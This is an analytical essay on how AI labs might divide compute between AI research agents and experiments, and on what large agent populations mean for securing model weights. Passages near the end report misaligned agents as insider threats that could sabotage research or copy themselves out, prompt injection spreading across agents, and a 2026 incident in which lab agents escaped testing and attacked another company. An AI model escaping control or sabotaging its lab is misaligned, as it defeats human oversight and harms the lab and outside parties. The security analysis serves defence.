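At 1 per cent of a lab's compute, agents take little away from experiments. If AI did all the research, the trade-off would be much sharper, because chips running AI researchers would be unavailable for experiments. OpenAI already says that compute limits its progress, and expects this limit to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

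Economists have a standard way to treat this kind of choice, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which they usually apply to workers and machines. For a lab with a fixed amount of research compute, let

- s be the share that runs AI researchers, so that 1 − s runs experiments
- a be the amount of research labour that one unit of compute provides
- α be the weight of labour in research, from 0 to 1
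- ρ measure how easily labour and experiments replace each other

*research output = [α × (a × s)^ρ + (1 − α) × (1 − s)^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

If ρ is 1, labour and experiments replace each other perfectly. If it is below 0, they are complements, meaning that having more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The lab does best when moving one more chip in either direction would gain it nothing, which happens when

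*s ÷ (1 − s) = (α ÷ (1 − α))^(1/(1 − ρ)) × a^(ρ/(1 − ρ))*

The sign of ρ determines whether a lab should give its AI researchers a larger or smaller share of its research compute as they improve. The table starts from a lab that gives them half (α is 0.5 and a is 1) and shows the best share once each unit of compute provides 10 or 1,000 times as much labour.

| ρ | Best share after a tenfold gain | Best share after a thousandfold gain |
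|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 0 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| −0.1 | 45 per cent | 35 per cent |
| −0.2 | 41 per cent | 24 per cent |
| −0.4 | 34 per cent | 12 per cent |
| −1 | 24 per cent | 3 per cent |

When ρ is negative, a lab should give its AI researchers fewer chips as they get better. If one agent can plan and interpret a week of experiments in a minute, a handful of agents will keep the whole cluster busy, and the lab should use the chips it saves to run more experiments. With ρ at −0.2, when each chip provides a thousand times the labour, the AI researchers' share of chips falls by about half, but total labour still rises about 480-fold.

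The best split of compute depends on how much more efficient AI researchers become relative to experiments. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to run every model, AI researchers and many of their experiments both need less compute, so the best split hardly changes. A gain in *a* means that AI researchers get more done with the same chips while experiments need as much compute as before, for example because the models reason better or waste fewer tokens.

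A lab can miss the best share by a wide margin and still get most of the speed-up. In the example with ρ at −0.2 and a thousandfold gain, the best split makes research 12.3 times as fast as at the start. Keeping the share at 50 per cent makes it 10.4 times as fast, cutting it to 6 per cent makes it 9.9 times as fast, and cutting it to 1 per cent makes it only 5.5 times as fast. A lab that doesn't know ρ can therefore do fairly well with any share from about 6 to 50 per cent, though it would run about eight times as many copies at 50 per cent as at 6.

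### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labs can substitute compute for labour. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that period. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how much labs changed their mix of compute and labour in response. This elasticity equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so a value above 1 means that ρ is positive.

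The elasticity is 2.58 when the model uses compute itself as the input. For every 1 per cent that compute became cheaper relative to wages, labs used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee, as they would if compute could easily replace people.

Their other model assumes that experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs to teach a lab anything, so its input is the number of these near-frontier experiments. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that labour couldn't easily replace them. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

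Under the allocation rule, the two results imply very different shares. After a thousandfold gain from an even split, the lab would give practically all its research compute to AI researchers if the elasticity were 2.58, but only 0.1% if it were zero.

Whitfill and Wu leave open which model is right. They had better data for the one based on raw compute, but they point out that if that model were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed its result, and it changed the result completely. This favours complements, but only slightly, because the data are weak.

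The worst problem is research compute, which labs rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply that research other than final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs did. An error of constant size would not affect the result, because the method uses only changes. But with a fixed ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the model that uses this number can be estimated only from changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu also assume that sales and operations staff make up a constant share of the headcounts, which is hard to believe for OpenAI because it launched ChatGPT during the period.

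### The bottleneck argument and Forethought's reply

The same parameter, ρ, also affects how fast AI research could go. If ρ is below zero and compute is fixed, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour is added. In Whitfill and Wu's model, progress then can't keep accelerating through better software alone unless new ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

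Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, if labour and compute have equal weight, unlimited labour would speed up research by at most a factor of 2 at a ρ of −1, 6 at −0.4, 32 at −0.2 and about 1,000 at −0.1. Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI researchers used an estimate of −0.4, for American manufacturing, to argue that a software-driven take-off would soon fizzle out.

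Forethought thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. Most come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but automation would raise it by a factor of thousands or more. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. They also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods ρ is close to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, which a lab full of fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

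Another argument is that the bottleneck is experiments, and that labs need compute only to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't add to those because the frontier moves too. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could run fell sharply over ten years, since training runs grew much faster than the stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

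That reply is a strong argument against the extreme view that only the largest experiments matter, and it is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero. It is weaker against the milder view that the largest experiments matter a good deal, because labs were also hiring fast during those years and the extra staff may have hidden some of the loss.

Forethought gives most weight to two other arguments. The first is that there are several routes to better AI, such as learning from small experiments or building better tools around existing models, and a compute bottleneck would have to block all of them. The second is that the low ceilings are implausible, because trillions of superintelligent researchers starting work today would surely speed up algorithmic progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. Forethought's best guess for ρ is therefore between −0.2 and 0.

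The point about ceilings is an intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and the AI researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 seem to have had a different intuition. Most of them expected 900 times as much labour to make progress 2.5 to 10 times as fast. With equal weights and an allowance for duplicated work, the formula makes research 11 to 18 times as fast if ρ is 0, 6 to 8 times if it is −0.2, and about 4 times if it is −0.4. The researchers' answers fit a ρ between −0.4 and −0.2 better than one between −0.2 and 0.

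Forethought calls its work a rough research note and doesn't rule out a hard bottleneck. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 or more within a year. It also notes that the predictions differ little for values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 until AI supplies more than about a thousand times as much labour as people do.

If the plausible range for ρ is −0.4 to 0, a lab whose AI researchers had improved a thousandfold should give them between 12 and 50 per cent of its research compute. Duplicated work would lower the top of that range. Greenblatt's formula sets ρ to zero and gives labour a weight of 0.55, so AI researchers would normally get 55 per cent. If extra chips only increase the number of copies, and doubling the copies multiplies total effort by 1.3, the best share drops to about a third.

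### Whether to run any copies at all

Inference Magazine goes further than the bottleneck argument and argues that a lab should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. It says that human researchers already have long lists of experiments they lack the compute to run. If an agent's ideas are only 90 per cent as good as the best researcher's, any chip used to run the agent or test its ideas displaces a better experiment. The lab should start using agents if their ideas are 105 per cent as good.

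The magazine supports this by citing Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, who guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme about five times as fast. It adds that a lab with idle compute could easily hire more researchers, since salaries are small next to the cost of a cluster. It also says hiring more people may not always help, because each newcomer takes compute from someone with better judgement.

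Douglas's guess actually implies that labour is worth something. If ten times the compute gives five times the progress, compute has an exponent of 0.7, and with constant returns to scale that leaves 0.3 for labour. (If labour were worthless at the margin, ten times the compute should have given ten times the progress, although the time that experiments take could also account for the shortfall.) With a ρ of zero and human researchers who need no chips, the best share for agents is

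*s = 0.3 − 0.7 ÷ R*

where R is the number of human-equivalents that the lab could run for each of its human researchers if it used all its research compute. When R is below 2.3, the best share is zero, as the magazine says. At 10 it is 23 per cent, and it never rises above 30.

In Greenblatt's example of expensive early systems, which cost ten times as much as a human expert, a company could run 20,000 human-equivalents on all its compute. If half of that compute is for research and the company has 2,000 researchers, R is 5 and the best share is 16 per cent, even if the copies are exactly as good as the people they work beside. So the zero-copies rule holds only when AI researchers are extremely expensive or when more labour of the same quality adds almost nothing.

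Spending at OpenAI also suggests that labour is a substantial cost. The company spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. If half of that year's cloud bill was for research, compute made up about $8 billion of the total, and most of the other $11 billion presumably went on staff. OpenAI would not spend that much on staff if it thought extra labour was nearly worthless.

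The magazine's argument has held up much better as a rule about whose ideas to test. At OpenAI, people still choose which ideas to pursue, while agents mostly write code, fix infrastructure and watch training runs. This work can save experiment compute, for example when an agent notices at midnight that a run has gone wrong and stops it. The magazine did not expect this help to raise output much, since Douglas had said that writing code was a small part of the job. But it said agents might help by building better tests of whether an experiment had worked.

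Its guess that 60 per cent of compute goes to customers and 10 per cent to experiments looks less accurate. At Anthropic, customers now get less than a third, and spending on final training runs suggests that other research is by far the largest use of compute.

### Is 6 per cent reasonable?

In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, the share of compute that runs AI researchers levels off at 6 per cent while the share for experiments keeps rising.

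| Period | AI researchers | Experiments | AI researchers' share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 2025 | 3 per cent | 5 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 2026 | 4 per cent | 6 per cent | 40 per cent |
| First quarter of 2027 | 6 per cent | 14 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Second quarter | 6 per cent | 21 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Third quarter | 6 per cent | 28 per cent | 18 per cent |
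| Fourth quarter | 6 per cent | 35 per cent | 15 per cent |

The last column follows the pattern that a production function with a negative ρ would produce, although Dean did not use one. The AI researchers' share of compute rises while they take over work from people, then falls as they become so good that experiments are the scarcer input. With ρ at −0.2, the drop from 40 to 15 per cent would be right if each unit of compute came to provide about 3,500 times as much labour. With ρ at −0.4, it would be right if each unit came to provide about 120 times as much.

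Dean's starting point is probably wrong. It puts training runs at 40 per cent of compute in 2024 and experiments at 4 per cent, whereas Denain and Wu's figures imply that the final runs for released models took about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute that year. Dean may count trial runs and unreleased models as training, which would explain some of the difference. If labs already use a third or more of their compute for experiments of some kind, they would not have to change much to reach 35 per cent by the end of 2027. The main change would be in the agents' share, which would have to grow from perhaps 1 or 2 per cent to 6 per cent.

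A 6 per cent share looks defensible, if a little low. Dean's researchers and experiments together get 41 per cent of the company's compute in the final quarter. If AI researchers should have 12 to 50 per cent of that, they would take 5 to 20 per cent of all the company's compute. After a thousandfold gain, choosing 6 per cent would reduce the company's research speed by about 4 per cent if ρ is −0.2 and by 29 per cent if ρ is 0. With a 20 per cent share, the company would run over three times as many copies at the same speed.

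Monitoring the agents also takes compute. Dean assumes that a model that uses a tenth as much compute checks about half of everything the agents read and write, which adds 5 per cent to the compute they use. If a lab had a model as capable as the agents check every action, monitoring would take about as much compute as the agents themselves, and the share of the lab's compute used would rise from 6 per cent to 12 per cent.

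Dean's split is harder to reconcile with the speed of research in the scenario, which reaches 2,000 times the normal pace in the final quarter. With ρ at −0.2 and compute fixed, unlimited labour could not raise research above 32 times its starting pace. Experiments get about 22 times as much compute as in 2026, which raises the ceiling to around 700 times. Reaching 2,000 times would require either a ρ closer to zero, which would justify giving the AI researchers more than 6 per cent, or algorithms that greatly reduce the compute each experiment needs.

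## What the numbers mean for the security of the weights

A lab running a million copies of its best model has far fewer than a million sets of weights to guard, because a "copy" in these estimates is a session and one replica serves many sessions. The number of replicas is also a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one set and most methods that would give access to one replica would give access to the others too.

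### From sessions to replicas

For the first quarter of 2027, Dean forecasts 300,000 copies on 4,000 special chips, or 75 sessions per chip. With k chips per replica, the 5 TB of weights and 25 GB of KV cache per session give

*tokens per second for each session = 720 × k ÷ (5 + 1.875 × k)*

At the forecast speed of 230 tokens a second, each replica would therefore use about four chips, and there would be about 1,000 replicas. The table shows other ways to run the same 300,000 sessions on the same chips.

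| Chips per replica | Replicas | Sessions per replica | Tokens per second, each session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 75 | 105 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 150 | 165 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 300 | 230 |
| 8 | 500 | 600 | 288 |

Sessions run faster with fewer replicas, because the chips use less of their bandwidth to read the same weights. The calculation leaves out the time chips lose communicating with each other. If those losses cut the usable bandwidth to 80 per cent, the company would need about eight chips per replica to maintain the same speed, and it would have 500 replicas. The forecast has 600,000 copies of a smaller model running by the end of 2027, for which the same method gives about 1,700 replicas.

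The numbers are similar for present hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Five per cent of that is 85,000 H100e, which would hold between 1,100 and 2,800 replicas if the chips were all H100s and each replica used 30 to 80 of them. The same computing power in GB300s is 34,000 chips, or about 470 replicas if each fills a 72-chip rack. OpenAI's research agents probably need fewer replicas than this today. The estimated 3,800 sessions in October 2026 would need about 240 replicas with 16 sessions on each, as in aistack's test of Kimi K3, or 13 replicas with 300 on each.

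These counts cover only the weights loaded for inference. A lab also keeps the weights in storage, and researchers may have made their own copies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 ways to steal a model, one of which is to take an additional, less secure copy. It notes that one such copy can undo otherwise thorough security. A forgotten copy on a test server may therefore be a bigger danger than a thousand well-guarded copies running inference.

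### One theft is enough

If each replica has a chance p of being the source of a theft in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft from n replicas is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

The table uses an invented p of one in 10,000. The last column adds a 10 per cent chance, also invented, that an attacker finds a flaw common to all the replicas.

| Replicas | Independent risks only | With a shared flaw as well |
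|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 per cent | 10.0 per cent |
| 100 | 1.0 per cent | 10.9 per cent |
| 1,000 | 9.5 per cent | 18.6 per cent |
| 3,000 | 25.9 per cent | 33.3 per cent |
| 300,000 | nearly 100 per cent | nearly 100 per cent |

The bottom row shows the result of mistaking sessions for sets of weights. In the other rows, how much the number of replicas matters depends on p. If p were one in a million, going from 1,000 replicas to 3,000 would raise the total risk only from 10.1 to 10.3 per cent.

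A very low p seems more realistic. The replicas in a data centre have the same guards and run the same software on the same kind of chip, so an attacker who can copy one can usually copy another. The independent part of the risk comes from faults specific to one machine, such as a missed update or a chip that someone has tampered with. For example, RAND describes a break-in at LastPass, a company that stores passwords, that began with a software flaw on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. But a lab can check thousands of identical servers automatically, which it can't do with home computers.

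A shared flaw can affect a huge number of machines, as when the WannaCry ransomware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. RAND recommends several independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If each layer independently had a 10 per cent chance of failing, two would fail together 1 per cent of the time and four 0.01 per cent. Real layers are never quite independent, since the same administrator or supplier may be involved in several of them, but adding a layer would still improve security far more than removing half the replicas.

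RAND asks for two such layers at the third of its five security levels, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, level 4 should stop most operations by state hackers, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, puts both companies at level 3 or just below it. The chance of a shared weakness that a capable government could exploit is therefore probably high already, and extra replicas can't add much to it.

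### Sites and operators

The number of sites matters more than the number of replicas, since each site has its own guards, cables and maintenance staff. Research agents don't need many sites. By Dean's power figures, 85,000 H100s draw about 85 megawatts, and B200s with the same total computing power draw about 60. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so all its research agents could fit in a small part of one large site.

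RAND's recommendations also focus on defending the site. At level 3, the lab keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. It may have separate copies for training, research and customers, but setting up another requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. At level 4, the lab draws a hard boundary around each "protected setup", which may be a single device or a whole data centre, so a hall with 1,000 replicas can count as one setup.

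The first draft of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It requires every system with direct access to the weights to sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and any large transfer between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They are much less of a problem for research agents, because replicas don't have to exchange anything with one another to do their work.

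Renting chips can be worse for security than adding replicas. RAND's level 3 bars outside services from any access to the weights and requires machines that the lab doesn't share with other organisations. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet level 4. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 shows that a lab can rent chips at short notice on a large scale. A lab that does this to run more agents may take on a new provider with its own employees and suppliers. Running a hundred sessions in that provider's data centre could easily add more exposure than running ten thousand in one the lab already secures.

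In *Security Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) expected that the main difficulty in reaching level 3 would be restricting the high-bandwidth connections that leave data centres. The forecast has China reaching level 5 a few months before the United States in late 2027, partly because China concentrates its effort in one development zone while American data centres are dispersed.

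### People with access

The independence formula fits people better than it fits replicas, because spies don't all fail or succeed together. Dean assumed that at the end of 2024 about 1,000 employees of a leading American lab could interact with the weights in their daily research. He also assumed, roughly in line with the record of the Manhattan Project, that 0.5 per cent of the staff with access to a lab's most sensitive research were leaking to a rival state. If the same rate held for people with access to the weights, the chance of at least one compromised person would be:

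| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10 per cent |
| 50 | 22 per cent |
| 100 | 39 per cent |
| 1,000 | 99 per cent |

The first three numbers are RAND's level 3 limits. Up to 20 people may make copies of the weights, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 may run their own code on them through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. A compromised employee would still have to get the weights out of the building, so these numbers are not probabilities of theft. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

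Automation could make it easier to cut the number of people with access. In Dean's forecast, the number of employees with access to the latest research secrets falls from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 and then 100 during 2027, because AI does much of the work and the company can compartmentalize the rest. The lab would then run more copies of the model while fewer people could steal it. But it would have to give programs some of the access that the departed researchers had.

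### Agents that work beside the weights

Most research agents don't need any special access. An agent that writes code sends text to a server and gets text back, as a paying customer does. It runs on the weights but can't read them. Agents that study the model's internals or fine-tune it need more access, because their tools have to work directly with the weights.

RAND assumes human users in its rules for such tools. One option is to let approved researchers run any code they like on the weights, with perhaps 50 accounts and a quota of 1 GB of output a month for each. Together, the accounts could take out at most 50 GB a month, so removing 5 TB would take more than eight years. If a lab gave the same quota to each of 300,000 sessions, they could take out 300 TB a month, or 60 full sets of weights. To prevent this, the lab would have to cap the total output of all its agents.

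Agents also share faults in a way that people don't, because they run on the same weights. An instruction hidden in a web page that misleads one of them could mislead thousands. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. Their first draft has no measures specific to that threat, though they say that defences against states also address much of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped internal testing and attacked another company, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Some of the agents also reached OpenAI's internal research systems.

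Under the draft standard, agents would run their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves that hold the weights, and only code that the lab had tested and signed could run inside. An automated lab, however, would want its agents to improve the training and serving code, which runs inside the enclaves. RAND calls for two people to approve every change to sensitive code at level 3, and for a wait of at least 24 hours at level 4. Hundreds of thousands of agents could propose changes far faster than any staff could read them. The lab would have to either accept slower research or let models approve other models' work, and a reviewing model might miss an error because it has the same fault as the model that made it.

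### How much the agents write

The number of sessions matters directly for one defence, which is limiting how fast data can leave the data centre. Weights are large files, so a low enough limit makes them slow to steal. RAND's level 4 uses hardware to limit all continuous output from a protected setup to roughly 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. At that rate, an attacker who had defeated every other defence would still need about 20 years to copy out the weights.

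A large population of agents would overwhelm a limit like that with ordinary work. Dean's 300,000 copies write 69 million tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, that is 276 MB a second:

- RAND's yearly allowance for 5 TB of weights: 250 GB, which the agents use up in 15 minutes
- the full size of the weights: 5 TB, which they reach in five hours

The few thousand agents that OpenAI ran in October 2026 would already have exceeded the allowance. At 50 tokens a second each, 3,800 sessions produce about 760 KB a second. If the weights take up 1.4 TB, as Kimi K3's do, those sessions would use up a year's allowance in about a day.

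Compressing the text would help modestly, and keeping the agents' reasoning inside the boundary, so that only their commands and results leave, would help more. But even if only one token in a hundred left the setup, Dean's copies would use up the year's allowance in about 25 hours. The safety margin is also thinner than the file size suggests. RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to reproduce dangerous abilities, and advises labs to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

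A lab could run the experiments inside the same boundary as the weights, so that hardly any text had to leave. That would bring the agents' untested code closer to the weights, which the draft standard is meant to prevent. The standard instead places one boundary inside another. Text that leaves an enclave holding the weights enters a wider network, where the agents run their experiments and which is cut off from the internet. With a large population of agents, the inner boundary would have to let a fairly large amount of text through, so security would depend more on the outer one.

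One of the most heated disputes among RAND's experts was whether such limits are worth having. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that would barely affect legitimate work, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The figures above favour the sceptics' view that the limits would be very harmful to legitimate work, at least for a limit as tight as 5 per cent a year around a system that runs hundreds of thousands of agents.

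### A model for sale and a model kept inside

Research agents add little exposure if customers use the same model, and more if they don't. A lab that gave 44 per cent of its compute to customers and 5 per cent to research agents, all running one model, would have about nine customer replicas for every research replica. The difference in output is even larger. OpenAI's API was processing 21.6 trillion tokens a day by the end of March 2026. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, as Epoch AI assumes, the API sent customers about 10 TB of text a day, roughly 150 times the output of 3,800 research sessions.

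Selling access to a model also creates risks that using it for research doesn't. The model has to be available online at all hours, often through other companies' clouds, and anyone with an account can probe it. Customers can also copy some of its abilities without access to the weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Protecting research agents would not prevent this. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse Chinese AI companies of distilling American frontier models.

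If the lab doesn't release the model, research accounts for most of the weights' exposure, alongside training and testing, but the total can be much smaller. RAND assumed in its benchmarks that frontier models must be reachable over the internet, which rules out the strongest kinds of isolation. A lab that used a model only for its own research could run it on a closed network in one or two buildings.

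But a withheld model is also a more tempting target, because a government that can't buy access to it may see theft as the only way to get it. Thiergart and colleagues, who designed their standard mainly for a lab close to fully automating its research, argue that a frontier model's economic value then comes increasingly from its use inside the lab rather than from sales. Withholding a model therefore reduces the risk of theft only if the lab takes the chance to isolate it. If the lab leaves the model on the systems it built for serving customers, the weights become more valuable and most of the ways to steal them remain.

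### What a thief could run

A thief who steals the weights can run only as many sessions as their own chips allow. The table is based on aistack's figure of 16 sessions of Kimi K3 on eight B300 chips, and on a price of $50,000 per chip, which is Dean's figure for the slightly older B200. The last column shows the case where the model needs 100 times as much compute to match an expert.

| Thief's chips | Approximate cost | Sessions | Expert-level workers at 100 times the compute |
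|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $400,000 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | $50 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 100,000 | $5 billion | 200,000 | 2,000 |

The 0.16 could mean one worker at about a sixth of the normal speed.

The last column is the basis of an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for GovAI. He imagines that the compute used to train frontier models stays near the level of GPT-5 while the compute used to run them on each task rises a hundredfold. A thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every task. If a model costs $1 billion to train and a business needs $100 million of inference to use it, theft saves about 91 per cent of the total. If the inference costs $10 billion, theft saves only 9 per cent. Ord concludes that scaling up inference would somewhat reduce the value of securing the weights.

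He makes an exception for thieves who want very good performance on a few tasks, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon. Longer reasoning helps these thieves because it brings more models up to the standard they need. One slow worker from the table, running on a $400,000 machine, might be enough for them.

There are other reasons to doubt that the reduction is large. The savings of 91 and 9 per cent in the example are relative to the cost of building the same model, and many thieves couldn't build it at any price. RAND points out that whoever holds the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer can't take them back. Running costs also fall quickly, so a thief can keep the weights until the model is cheaper to run. If software efficiency keeps doubling every six months, the cost will fall a hundredfold in a little over three years. If prices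 keep falling at the rate they have been, it will take less than two.

The argument also depends on what labs use the extra inference for. Ord separately considers the case where they use it during training, to produce better data for the next model. Much of what a lab spends on inference then goes into improving the weights, so a thief gets the benefit without paying for it.

A thief who wanted to automate AI research would be held back less by a shortage of chips than the table suggests, because each extra copy adds less research effort than the one before. With a tenth as many copies as the lab, the thief would have 20 per cent of its research effort if λ is 0.7 and 40 per cent if it is 0.4. The thief would also be short of chips for experiments, and by Greenblatt's formula, a tenth of the lab's compute for both copies and experiments would make software progress about a fifth as fast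 as the lab's. That is a serious handicap, but a rival several years behind might still gain a great deal.

Some thieves would also have plenty of chips. In Dean's compute forecast, China pools its AI development by the end of 2027 and uses about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute for it, or 12 million H100e, compared with 15 to 20 million for the leading American company. On those figures, a Chinese project with stolen weights could run more than half as many copies as the lab that trained the model. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for a thief who wants to sell the model's services on a large scale, and weakest for the governments and terrorists that most worry security planners.

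A thief who lacks chips might prefer the lab's research findings, since a better algorithm gets more out of each chip. Findings are also much harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's report on weights, explains that weights can stay on a few secured servers, whereas insights spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Dean estimates that stealing insights takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, though his figures, 1 KB a month for insights and 2 TB for weights, differ by a factor of two billion.

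Any agent working on a problem has some of the lab's knowledge in its context, so the number of sessions is a fair measure of how exposed the lab's findings are, though not of how exposed its weights are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle of their defence, so that few people or systems have all the information. A lab could apply this to agents more strictly than to people, since it chooses what each session can read and can delete the session afterwards. But agents that can't see each other's results are more likely to repeat each other's work.
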